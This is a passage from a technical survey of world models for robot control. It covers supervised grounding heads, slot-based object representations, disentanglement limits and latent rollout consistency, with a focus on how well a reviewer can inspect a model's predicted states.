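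The planner in the table chooses actions from the current and goal latent states without a rollout, so its results show that the encoder improved but do not measure the accuracy of predicted states. In a separate test on the cube task, the error of predicted latent states after 30 steps fell by 67%. This is encouraging, but the two models have different latent spaces, so equal distances may not represent equal physical errors.

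Giving a model the joint readings as input may not have the same effect. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) tested a model similar to DINO-WM whose dynamics model received the position of the robot's hand as input. The position recovered from its latent state was still off by more than the task allowed, and success at stacking improved only when the hand's position became a training target. The best choice of targets also varied. On a coffee-making task, supervising the object alone helped, but supervising a second quantity as well did not. Each model had only one training run, however.

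Depth cameras provide labels for the whole scene without anyone having to name its contents. Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, trained LeWorldModel on about 31,000 frames from a farm robot and added the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}} = 1 - \cos\left(E(x^{\text{colour}}),\ \mathrm{sg}(E(x^{\text{depth}}))\right)$$

which pulls the encoding of each colour image towards the encoding of its depth image. The error of a linear probe for the robot's own motion fell by about a third. Predictions became slightly less accurate on familiar terrain and more accurate in unfamiliar simulated environments. Khan also enlarged the dynamics model during training and did not test this change separately, so depth may not deserve all the credit. Early planning tests were inconclusive.

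A vase and its broken pieces have different shapes, so depth images could in principle distinguish them. But the same encoder processes both images. If it leaves the vase out of both encodings, they can match perfectly, and the loss does nothing to correct the omission.

### The ball that LeWorldModel ignored

Grounding can matter most when the ordinary loss misses something the task requires. In an environment built for *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, a white ball bounces around by itself, and a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

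The researchers trained LeWorldModel on this task and compared pairs of frames. For each pair, they measured the distance between the latent states and the distance each ball had moved. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the rankings of the pairs by each distance. The correlation was 0.423 for the white ball and −0.010 for the red one. Probes also showed that the red ball was almost absent from the latent states. A linear probe recovered its position with $r = 0.16$, compared with 0.997 for the white ball.

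SIGReg did not prevent this, because one bouncing ball provides plenty of variation. Moving the red ball barely changed the distance between the predicted and goal latent states, so the planner had little basis for choosing actions. When the goal was four actions away, the agent reached it in 1.1% of tests.

To fix this, the researchers trained a small head to predict the objects' bounding boxes. Each box $b_i$ consists of a centre, a width and a height. When several balls look the same, no order among them is correct, so the target has to stay the same if two balls swap places. A plain sum of positions would do that, but balls at 1 and 5 have the same sum as balls at 2 and 4. The researchers instead used waves of several frequencies, the columns of a matrix $W$:

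$$y = \sum_i \left[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\right]$$

With a frequency of 1, the cosines for balls at 1 and 5 add up to 0.82, and those for balls at 2 and 4 add up to −1.07. Using several frequencies makes it unlikely that two different arrangements give the same target.

The head's error on encoded states trains the encoder, and its error on predicted states trains the encoder and the dynamics model. The head itself learns only from encoded states. This was meant to keep training stable, but it should also make the head more honest for a reviewer, because it never learns to correct a bad prediction. The results cover five planning runs of 200 tests each:

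| Other balls | LeWorldModel, 4 actions | With head, 4 actions | LeWorldModel, 8 actions | With head, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 81.2% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 67.2% | 0.4% | 13.0% |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. The head helped much less on tasks that LeWorldModel could already do. Success on Push-T rose from 91.2% to 95.2%. That is ten more successes in 250 tests, which could be luck, although three other standard tasks also improved by 2 to 5 percentage points.

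With one other ball, the head raised the red ball's correlation to 0.431, while the white ball's fell from 0.423 to 0.325. A linear probe still recovered the white ball's position with $r = 0.995$, so the model doesn't appear to have given up information about it to make room for the red ball. The latent distance now depends on both balls, so it follows either one less closely. With three other balls, the model did lose some information about them, and their probe score fell from 0.91 to 0.86. All of the balls were training targets, so neither result shows what happens to an object without a label.

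The head has only two layers, and the researchers report that the encoder began to neglect objects again when they made it slightly deeper. A likely reason is that a powerful head can extract a position even when the encoder represents it faintly or in a tangled form. The head's error is then small, so the encoder receives little training signal to represent the position more clearly. A shallow head can extract the position accurately only if the encoder makes it easy to read.

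The labels came from the simulator. When the researchers randomly shifted the box edges by about 1% of the image width, success with three other balls fell from 81.2% to 75.9%, still far above LeWorldModel's 2.7%. They also showed that pretrained vision models can find and track the objects automatically, but they did not report how well an agent plans after training on those labels.

More detailed labels can reduce success. With three other balls, the success rate was only 55.0% when the target was a list of positions, speeds and angles. An encoder given single frames can't determine speeds, so requiring it to match them may have disrupted training.

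### What an auxiliary loss has to preserve

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove a theorem about heads of this kind. Let $o$ be an observation, $E$ the encoder, $T$ the dynamics model, and $P$ a head trained to predict some quantity $p(o)$. Assume that the environment is deterministic, with $g(o,a)$ the observation that follows action $a$, and that training reaches zero error:

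$$T(E(o),a) = E(g(o,a)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(E(o)) = p(o)$$

Then two observations must have different latent states if $p$ differs between them now, or would differ after some sequence of actions applied to both.

The proof is by contradiction. If the two observations shared a latent state, the same actions would produce the same predicted states for both. Since the predictions are perfect, the latent states of the real outcomes would also match at every step, so the head would give the same output for both. But $p$ differs at some step, so at least one of those outputs would be wrong, and the head makes no errors.

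Yu and colleagues illustrate this with images that contain between zero and eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the head predicts a reward that the agent earns only when there are exactly four. The reward has two values, but an image with two objects is two additions away from earning it, and an image with one is three away. The theorem therefore requires nine different latent states, and the trained encoder formed nine clusters. When trained on the reward alone, the encoder separated the counts only roughly, and when trained on latent prediction alone, it collapsed all the states into one cluster.

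If $p$ records whether the vase is upright, the encoder has to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one. If the camera can see the glue, the encoder also has to distinguish a loose vase from one that is glued down, because the same push would topple only the loose one. If $p$ is only the robot's position and the broken pieces don't slow the robot down, the theorem allows all of these states to merge but doesn't require it. In the counting experiment, clusters of equivalent images sometimes spread out during training.

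The guarantee assumes zero loss, which real training never reaches, and two latent states can count as different even when the difference is too small for a probe to detect. A version of the theorem for limited data covers only differences that appear in the training data, so it doesn't apply to a falling vase if the model was never trained on one. The theorem also assumes that each observation determines what happens next, which a single video frame of a moving ball does not.

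Reward is the label that developers are most likely to have already. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tests a two-valued feature that the agent could not influence but had to respond to, as a driver responds to a traffic light. After training with any of four methods that did not use rewards, probes could not recover the feature better than chance. Adding a reward loss made it perfectly decodable but did not preserve irrelevant features. Reconstruction preserved all the features. A reward loss would therefore not keep the vase on the way to the door decodable if the vase had no effect on reward.

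### Labels, lists and unlisted objects

Outside simulators, labels for anything but the robot's own body require a detector or human annotators, and both can label only what is visible. This makes grounding hardest in the cluttered places where a reviewer would want it most.

The list of variables is a more serious restriction, because somebody has to write it before training. Two of the studies show its effect on the same task, both starting from LeWorldModel. Bounding boxes record the gripper's position but not its rotation, and a linear probe for the gripper's yaw scored $r = 0.10$ both with and without the bounding-box head. PSG-JEPA included yaw among its labels and made it easy to decode. If developers list only the vase, a reviewer may get a very accurate report on it and no sign that a lamp is about to fall.

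Supervising some features can also make unlabelled ones easier to decode. *Improving World Models using Supervision with Co-Evolving Linear Probes* trained a network to predict the next laser distance readings in a version of the game Flappy Bird. It trained a linear probe at the same time and used the probe's loss to train the network as well. The supervised features became easier to decode, and so did some that had no labels. Overall, adding the probe helped about as much as doubling the size of the model. Features closely related to the labelled ones probably gain the most, which would explain why the bird's surroundings benefited and the gripper's yaw did not.

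Grounding could still make unlisted objects harder to read by leaving less capacity for them. Khan enlarged the dynamics model during training out of a similar worry that a limited model pushes the encoder towards simple latent states and works against the depth loss. The drop in probe scores with three other balls also fits this concern, although 128 latent numbers should be more than enough for four positions. The difficulty may be in what the encoder learns rather than in how much the latent state can hold.

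A direct test would put several unlabelled objects in the scene, train models with and without grounding at several latent sizes, and fit new probes for those objects on held-out episodes. None of these studies did this. Until one does, a reviewer can trust a grounded variable to within its measured error, but has to check separately whether the planner uses it and whether the latent state still encodes anything outside the list of named variables.

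## Do object-based latent states make predictions easier to inspect?

Grounding requires somebody to list the important variables before training. Object-based latent states require a weaker assumption, that a scene consists of separate objects. The model divides its latent state into vectors called slots, each meant to hold one object, and nobody has to specify the objects in advance. If the vase has its own slot, a reviewer can follow that slot through a rollout and decode it into a picture of the vase alone.

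### How slot attention finds objects

Many object-based world models get their slots from slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An image network first computes a feature vector $u_i$ for each location in the image, including the location's coordinates. The $K$ slots $s_j$ begin as random vectors. Slot attention scores how well each slot fits each location and converts the scores into shares:

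$$b_{ij} = \frac{k(u_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{b_{il}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a space of $d$ dimensions. The shares at each location add up to 1, so one slot's share can rise only if another's falls. For example, if there are two slots and they score 2 and 0 at a location, they get 88% and 12% of it.

Each slot then averages the features of all locations, weighted by its share of each location, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. The updated slots compete again, usually for three rounds in total. After the first round a slot may still cover parts of several objects, but by the second the slots specialise in single objects.

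A decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size colour image $c_j$ and a mask $\mu_j$, which gives the slot's share of every pixel $p$. The reconstructed image is the sum

$$\hat{x}_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mu_{jp}\, c_{jp}$$

and training minimises its pixel error. Nothing in this loss mentions objects. Giving each object its own slot is presumably the easiest way for one decoder to draw many different scenes from vectors of limited size.

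Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true outlines of the objects, scoring chance agreement as 0% and perfect agreement as 100%. The masks scored 98.8% on rendered scenes with up to six objects and 91.3% on flat coloured shapes, but only 69.4% on white shapes against black, where colour can't help separate neighbouring objects. On a third set of images, one training run in five divided the images into stripes instead of objects. Slots can also miss small objects because the loss is a pixel error, and the researchers expected difficulty with complicated backgrounds and textures.

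### Following a slot through a rollout

SOLD, a robot-control agent that Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) describe in *SOLD*, predicts the next set of slots from earlier slots and actions. Its dynamics model alternates between two kinds of attention. One combines each slot with its own past, which captures how an object moves by itself. The other combines all the slots at one moment, which captures interactions such as a push. Training gives the model one or more real frames, feeds its own predictions back into it, and minimises

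$$\sum_t \left(\lVert \hat{Z}_t - Z_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2\right)$$

where $Z_t$ is the set of slots that the encoder computes from the real frame and $\hat{x}_t$ is the image decoded from the predicted slots $\hat{Z}_t$. In the examples that Mosbach and colleagues show, the blocks and the parts of the robot stay in separate slots for 50 predicted frames.

SOLD's encoder first learns from random arm movements, which almost never lift a block. When the researchers froze the encoder at that point, blocks dissolved in the reconstructions as the arm lifted them. Training the encoder further on the agent's own experience solved the problem. Similarly, if no vase broke during training, a vase could dissolve in the reconstruction when it breaks.

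Another difficulty is that slots have no natural order. Because they begin as random vectors, the vase may occupy slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next, and a loss that compared slots by number would then penalise a correct prediction. STICA, the agent in Nishimoto and Matsubara's *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rearranges the slots into the closest match before computing the loss. SOLD instead starts each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, as does ObjectZero, from Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov's *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). Collu, Majellaro and colleagues (2024), in *Slot Structured World Models*, learn a fixed starting vector for each slot.

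These methods make it less likely that two objects swap slots, but they don't rule it out. A swap leaves the combined picture unchanged, because the sum over slots is the same in any order. But someone using slot 2 to track the vase would now be looking at the lamp. A reviewer therefore has to decode the slot at every step instead of identifying it once at the start.

Two objects can also merge into one vector. Collu and colleagues show this in C-SWM, an older world model whose encoder has no competition between slots. In a scene with two identical red circles, C-SWM encoded both in the same vector, so a prediction from that vector doesn't show which circle will move. Slot attention separated identical circles in a similar scene.

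Contact between objects remained hard to predict even with separate slots. For each predicted slot, Collu and colleagues checked whether the encoding of the true outcome was the closest match among all the encodings in the data. It was the closest in at least 97% of cases when predicting one step ahead. When predicting ten steps ahead, it was the closest in 88.0% of cases if only the agent moved and 68.3% if objects pushed one another in chains.

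### Performance against undivided models

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) present OC-STORM in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They mark the important objects by hand in about six to twelve frames of a game. A pretrained segmentation network then tracks these objects and supplies a vector for each. The world model predicts these vectors together with an ordinary latent state for the whole image.

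The next table compares four object-based agents with agents whose latent states are not divided into objects. Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%.

| Agent | Test | Object-based | Undivided | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLD | Four tasks that mainly need robot control, success rate | 89.4% | TD-MPC2 84.2%, DreamerV3 81.7%, SOLD without slots 55.1% | 3 |
| SOLD | Four odd-one-out tasks, success rate | 74.6% | DreamerV3 33.1%, TD-MPC2 17.3%, SOLD without slots 6.9% | 3 |
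| OC-STORM | 26 Atari games, mean score | 134.8% | STORM 114.2% | 5 |
| OC-STORM | 26 Atari games, median score | 43.8% | STORM 42.5% | 5 |
| STICA | Eight Safety Gym tasks, mean reward | 12.38 | DreamerV3 10.20, TD-MPC2 3.73 | 3 |
| ObjectZero | Two robot tasks | About the same | EfficientZeroV2, shown in charts | 3 |

SOLD's advantage is largest when the robot has to find the object that differs in colour from the others, which requires comparing objects. When the target was simply the red object, DreamerV3 was better at pushing it (97.1% against 82.8%) and at picking it up (96.7% against 85.8%). The version of SOLD without slots is a weak baseline, since it did far worse than DreamerV3. Slots evidently help SOLD, but they may help less in an agent designed around an undivided state.

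Most of STICA's advantage comes from its policy rather than its object-based world model. On two of its tasks, Nishimoto and Matsubara replaced only the undivided world model with an object-based one and found a marginal improvement. Larger gains came from using a policy that also works on separate objects and from training it to pay less attention to irrelevant ones. Safety Gym also counts unsafe events, but they compared only rewards.

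More than half of the rise in OC-STORM's mean comes from one game, Krull, where it scored 760% against STORM's 461%. It still scored higher than STORM in 18 games and lower in seven. The improvement was concentrated in the 13 games where the segmentation network could reliably find every important object, and the average barely changed in the others. Zhang and colleagues report that the network may fail to separate identical objects and that object vectors describe walls and open spaces badly, so the world model still needs the whole image. An unmarked vase would have to be found in that whole-image part, which is not divided into objects. Even the vectors for marked objects decode to the segmentation network's features, so producing a picture requires another decoder.

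ObjectZero adds slots to EfficientZeroV2, a relative of MuZero that plans by tree search. It performed almost as well as the original on both tasks. Its encoder is pretrained and frozen, so later training cannot remove an object from the encoded slots. The computation grows with the square of the number of slots, so cluttered scenes could require a lot of it.

The agents' own developers made all these comparisons, often on tasks chosen to reward reasoning about objects. The results suggest that a developer can divide the latent state into objects without losing performance on such tasks. None of the comparisons measures whether people find mistakes in a plan faster or more often when they can inspect one object at a time.

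### A model that draws well and grasps badly

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025), an object-based agent performed worse than DreamerV3. The agent's world model, DLPWM, represents a scene as a set of "particles", each with separate components for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. A particle therefore has more internal structure than a slot. The researchers expected this separation to help a policy cope with new combinations of shape and colour.

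On a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, DLPWM reconstructed images more accurately than DreamerV3, with a perceptual error (LPIPS) of 0.038 compared with 0.050. But after 15 predicted steps, both models had an error of about 0.08. DLPWM also rendered objects accurately in combinations of shape and colour that were absent from its training data.

The policy trained on these latent states still earned less reward than DreamerV3's. It learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it. Ferraro and colleagues tried two networks for combining the particles into one input for the policy, and the problem occurred with both.

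To find out why, they examined 39 contacts between the arm and an object, aligning the latent states by the moment of contact. In the latent states, the object's position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames before contact, while the arm was only close. These should change only once the arm touches the object.

Ferraro and colleagues propose that the model fails to clearly separate nearby objects. Part of the arm may then affect the cube's particle, changing its numbers although the cube has not moved. The policy receives these numbers as its description of the cube, so it would have the wrong position when grasping needs the most precision. Training in imagined rollouts would expose the policy to the same errors. The researchers also mention that objects occasionally swap particles, which would disturb the policy's input further.

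A shift of this kind can leave the reconstruction correct. If the position component moves two pixels to the right and the appearance component draws the object two pixels to the left of centre, the object still appears in the right place. The "position" component only sets where the decoder starts drawing, and the loss is computed on the finished image. This could explain how good reconstructions and unreliable object states occurred together, though Ferraro and colleagues did not test it.

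They also did not test whether the shift caused the policy to fail, which would require removing the shift and seeing whether the robot's grasp improved. They suggest giving the policy a running average of each particle alongside its current value to smooth out brief disturbances, but have not tried it. Each agent had only two training runs. SOLD's success at picking up blocks shows that at least one object-based agent can handle contact.

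The shift matters for inspection even if it doesn't explain the failed grasps. Someone checking whether the robot will knock over the vase needs the vase's predicted state to be right when the arm is near it, which is when DLPWM's object states were least reliable.

### Slots without pixel reconstruction

Most of these models rely on image reconstruction to keep their slots informative. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead take slots from a frozen encoder built on DINOv2 and train a dynamics model to predict future slots.

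Predicting slots is too easy in one respect. Most objects keep doing what they were doing, so a model can achieve a low error by extending each object's own path and ignoring the others. To prevent this, Nam and colleagues hide the recent history of one or more objects, leaving only the first frame to show which objects are missing. The model has to work out from the other objects what happened to them:

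$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{hidden } (i,\tau)} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,i}_\tau - s^i_\tau \rVert^2$$

The sum covers the hidden history and every object's future. If a ball changes direction while it is hidden, the best evidence for the change is whatever it hit.

On Push-T, all the models in the following comparison start from DINOv2's features.

| World model | Numbers per frame | Success |
|---|---|---|
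| DINO-WM, undivided image patches | 75,264 | 91.33% |
| DINO-WM's dynamics model with slots | 768 | 60.67% |
| Slots with a JEPA dynamics model | 768 | 76.00% |
| Causal-JEPA, with hidden objects | 768 | 88.67% |

Using slots alone lowered performance by 31 percentage points, but better training recovered nearly all of that loss, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Planning for 50 test cases took 673 seconds instead of 5,763.

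Nam and colleagues also tested the models on questions about videos of colliding objects. Removing image reconstruction from training reduced the share of correct answers from 79.4% to 44.9% for SlotFormer, an earlier slot-based model, but only from 83.1% to 80.1% for a model that handles each object's own motion separately from its interactions. Causal-JEPA reached 83.9% without reconstruction, using the same encoder. Hiding objects helped most with counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent, but hiding too many at once made the answers worse than hiding none.

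Reading Causal-JEPA's predicted slots would require a decoder trained afterwards, which might add detail that the slots don't contain. The theory behind the model also assumes that each slot already corresponds to one coherent object. If the frozen encoder has merged a vase and a table into one slot, training the dynamics model cannot separate them.

### Which object, but not which property

When a model divides a scene into objects correctly, a reviewer can tell which object a prediction concerns, but not what the numbers inside a slot mean. Adding more data doesn't solve this, for a reason that Locatello and other colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019).

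A disentangled representation is one in which each number corresponds to a single factor, such as position or colour. Take two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each following a standard bell curve, and mix them:

$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Like the original factors, the new numbers are independent and follow standard bell curves, but each depends on both factors. A decoder that first undoes the mixing draws exactly the same images, so no one can tell from images alone whether a model has learned the original factors or the mixed ones. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a joint density. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

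In LeWorldModel, for example, rotating the latent space changes neither term of the loss, so training does not favor a latent state whose first number is the vase's position over a rotated version of it.

Objects supply one assumption, that an image consists of regions which separate vectors can describe. This restricts mixing between slots but not within them. Let $R$ be a rotation and apply it to every slot. The error in predicting slots stays the same, because

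$$\lVert R\hat{s} - Rs \rVert = \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert$$

and the decoder and dynamics model can learn to undo the rotation. Position, colour and tilt may therefore be spread over all the numbers in a slot. A reviewer still needs a probe or decoder to separate them, and a slot whose mask covers the vase may contain nothing about a crack in it.

Slot attention processes every slot with the same networks, which makes probing easier because all slots tend to use a common format. A position probe fitted on labelled blocks might also work on an unlabelled vase, which would reduce the number of labels needed. The studies of agents described here did not test whether probes transfer between objects in this way.

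A further assumption, about change over time, is that an action changes only a few factors at once. If pushing the vase changes its position but not its colour, the numbers that change after a push probably encode position. *Do-JEPA* (2026) cites work showing that interventions can identify latent causal variables when observations alone cannot. Video alone is not enough because an unrestricted dynamics model predicts rotated slots just as well. The model also has to favour explanations in which few numbers change. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes a related distinction between dividing a state into objects and capturing how interventions change it.

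Labels resolve the ambiguity most directly, and developers can combine them with slots, but then somebody again has to choose the variables.

### Fixing the meaning in advance

*AXIOM*, from the company VERSES, avoids the ambiguity by building the meaning of the numbers into the model. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent without neural networks that treats each pixel as a point with coordinates and a colour. It explains the pixels as draws from a set of bell curves, one per object:

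$$(\text{pixel coordinates},\ \text{pixel colour}) \sim \mathcal{N}\left((p_k, c_k),\ \mathrm{diag}(e_k, \sigma_k)\right)$$

The centre of curve $k$ gives the object's position $p_k$ and colour $c_k$, while $e_k$ gives its width and height, and $\sigma_k$ allows for some variation in colour. A reviewer can read these values without a probe.

Motion is equally restricted. Each object follows one of several linear rules

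$$x_{t+1} = D_\ell\, x_t + b_\ell$$

where $x_t$ is the object's state. One rule might describe a ball in free flight and another its motion after a bounce. The model chooses a rule from the object's type, the action, and the type and distance of the nearest object. It adds rules when none of the existing ones fits, and every 500 frames it tries to simplify the conditions for choosing between them. A predicted path can therefore be read as a series of simple movements, with a stated condition for each change.

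VERSES designed ten games made of plain, single-coloured shapes and tested the agent on them. The table gives the total reward over the first 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. BBF is an agent that learns without a world model.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
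| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |

These figures show AXIOM behind both rivals on Drive and Cross, although the paper describes it as equal or better in every game. A version with a hand-set distance for detecting interactions beat both rivals on those two games. In several others AXIOM's lead is very large, and it used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. The test favours fast learners, though. The rivals improved with more play in games where they had seemed to learn nothing after 10,000 steps.

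VERSES did not test AXIOM on Atari or Minecraft. It leaves such games to future work, in which the model would need to learn from data the assumptions that engineers now build in. Some of these assumptions already caused difficulty in the simple games. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through, AXIOM classified them as new types of object and had to relearn their behaviour. Realistic images would be much harder for the model. A single bell curve describes a plain red square well, but a patterned vase would probably need several, and the reviewer would have to work out which ones belonged to the vase.

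## Do decoded predictions stay accurate as the model looks further ahead?

Most of the probe scores so far were measured on encoded states, but a reviewer who checks a plan also reads predicted states. These can mislead the reviewer in two ways, even when probes score well on encoded states. The dynamics model may predict an ordinary latent state that belongs to the wrong situation, so the decoder produces a sharp image of something that won't happen. Or the prediction may drift into a part of the latent space that encoded states never occupy, where a decoder trained only on encoded states had no training examples.

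### Measuring a rollout

In symbols, the two conditions that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set for a faithful model, once the encoder has seen enough frames, are

$$f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the encoding of what actually happened, $s$ is the true state of the environment, and primes mark values from any other episode. The condition on the right is state sufficiency. The condition on the left is not enough alone, because a collapsed model satisfies it perfectly, but researchers can test it without translating latent states into physical variables.

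To do so, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of a recorded episode, apply the dynamics model $H$ times with the recorded actions, and compare the prediction with the encoding of the real outcome. Over many episodes $e$, latent rollout consistency (LRC) is

$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoding at that step. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

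A small error at each step can ruin this score quickly. Suppose the dynamics model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step and multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. The error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then obeys a standard bound, which Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a single latent space*, use to design their training loss:

$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 centimetre, the largest possible errors in centimetres are:

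| Steps | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20.0 | 186.7 |

Prediction errors shrink when friction brings everything to rest, and grow when a pole is balanced on its end, because a slight tilt becomes a large one. If the true position varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the errors in the last column give an LRC of 99.9% after one step, 94% after five and 25% after ten. Checking only one step ahead would miss almost all of this decline. LeWorldModel's loss scores predictions only one step ahead, and *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) points out that LeWorldModel's rollouts can amplify early errors.

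LRC also has limitations. If the vase accounts for 1% of the variance in the latent state, a model that always predicts the vase's average condition can still score 99%. When outcomes are partly random, even a perfect model scores below 100%. As a check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the predicted states with probes and compared the results with the true physical states. LRC agreed well with the probes' accuracy across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

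### Breaking a perfect model on purpose

To see which measurements detect which faults, the researchers gave the planner the true simulator as its world model and added random noise in one place at a time. The task was a version of CartPole in which the agent has to swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart.

In the earlier case, where the dynamics were noisy and the latent state was the true state, LRC fell along with reward while the probes still decoded the state perfectly.

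The researchers then scrambled the state with a fixed, invertible network and added the same noise. Linear probes did badly even when the predictions were exact, while nonlinear probes still scored 1 when the predictions were useless. Neither type of probe was therefore a reliable test of whether the model predicted well.

Finally, they kept the dynamics exact and put the noise in the encoder. Probe scores stayed high, and reward could too, but LRC at 30 steps collapsed. The planner can recover from a slightly wrong starting point because it takes a new observation after every action, but a reviewer looking 30 steps ahead has no new observations to correct the error.

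### Three agents on three small tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested the trained models DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and latent prediction, without reconstruction. They used CartPole and two other tasks: Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole on a fixed hinge, and Reacher, where a two-link arm has to touch a target. The full state in each task can be described by three to six numbers. They trained every model four times on those numbers and four times on camera images, and tested it on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

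The table gives the CartPole results. Velocity error is a nonlinear probe's error on held-out episodes, as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

| World model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
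| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |

An LRC of 63.8% means the typical error is 60% of the spread between episodes, and an LRC of 29.6% means it is 84%. Ten steps is a fraction of a second here. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards when they learned from images. LeWorldModel had by far the most consistent rollouts, but it earned 151 from images, compared with 757 when it learned from the true state.

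LeWorldModel's reward is low because swinging the pole up takes much longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured consistency, and LeWorldModel's planner has no value head to estimate later rewards. Planning can also fail because of how the planner scores its options. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that models of this kind can fail at planning even when their latent states are usable.

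The 96.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because not much moves in ten short steps. A version of LeWorldModel that received only one frame still scored 79.4%, even though a velocity probe did worse on that version than the shuffled control did.

Random actions might have put DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in situations that were rare in their training, so the researchers repeated the test on episodes in which each model's own controller chose the actions. Consistency was the same or lower in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher from images, where it was higher.

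The same pattern appeared in a larger test, where a single TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 control tasks, showed no significant correlation between reward and 30-step LRC across tasks ($\rho = -0.11$, $p = 0.56$). On most of the walking-robot tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward even though its LRC was close to zero. Camera input can't explain the low LRC, because the model received the robot's state directly. LRC tended to be lower on tasks with more state variables ($\rho = -0.53$), so it may also be low for robots with many joints.

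### The velocity problem

In all three tasks, probes recovered positions well from images, with errors usually no more than 7% of the control's. For velocity, the figure was as high as 22%. A velocity error has little effect on the current image but makes each later one progressively less accurate.

To test how much this mattered, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-based CartPole models the true velocities during encoding, but not during the rollout. Ten-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8% for TD-MPC2 and from 96.7% to 99.6% for LeWorldModel. For DreamerV3 it fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because its encoder then relied on a signal that its dynamics model never received. None of the three models earned much more reward.

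Velocity is only part of the difficulty. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the images with the true state, scrambled by up to three invertible layers so that no information was missing. LeWorldModel solved the task only with one layer or none, and its rollouts got worse with each added layer. Reconstruction losses reward an encoder for keeping information in any form the decoder can decode, but the dynamics model may need a simpler form.

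Zhang and colleagues, who proved that a single frame cannot reveal velocity, tested rollouts more directly. They started two simulations from identical pictures but with opposite velocities, then checked whether the model's predictions separated as the simulations did. In Push-T, the simulations ended up more than 230 pixels apart, while the published LeWorldModel's predictions separated by less than 1% as much. The test is harsh because the researchers had to switch off the strong damping that the model was trained with.

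Their remedy, TI-JEPA, splits the latent state into two parts. The first encodes the current frame. The second represents velocity, which a small network computes from the differences between the encodings of recent frames. This network has no bias terms, so its output is exactly zero when the scene is motionless. The dynamics model predicts both parts.

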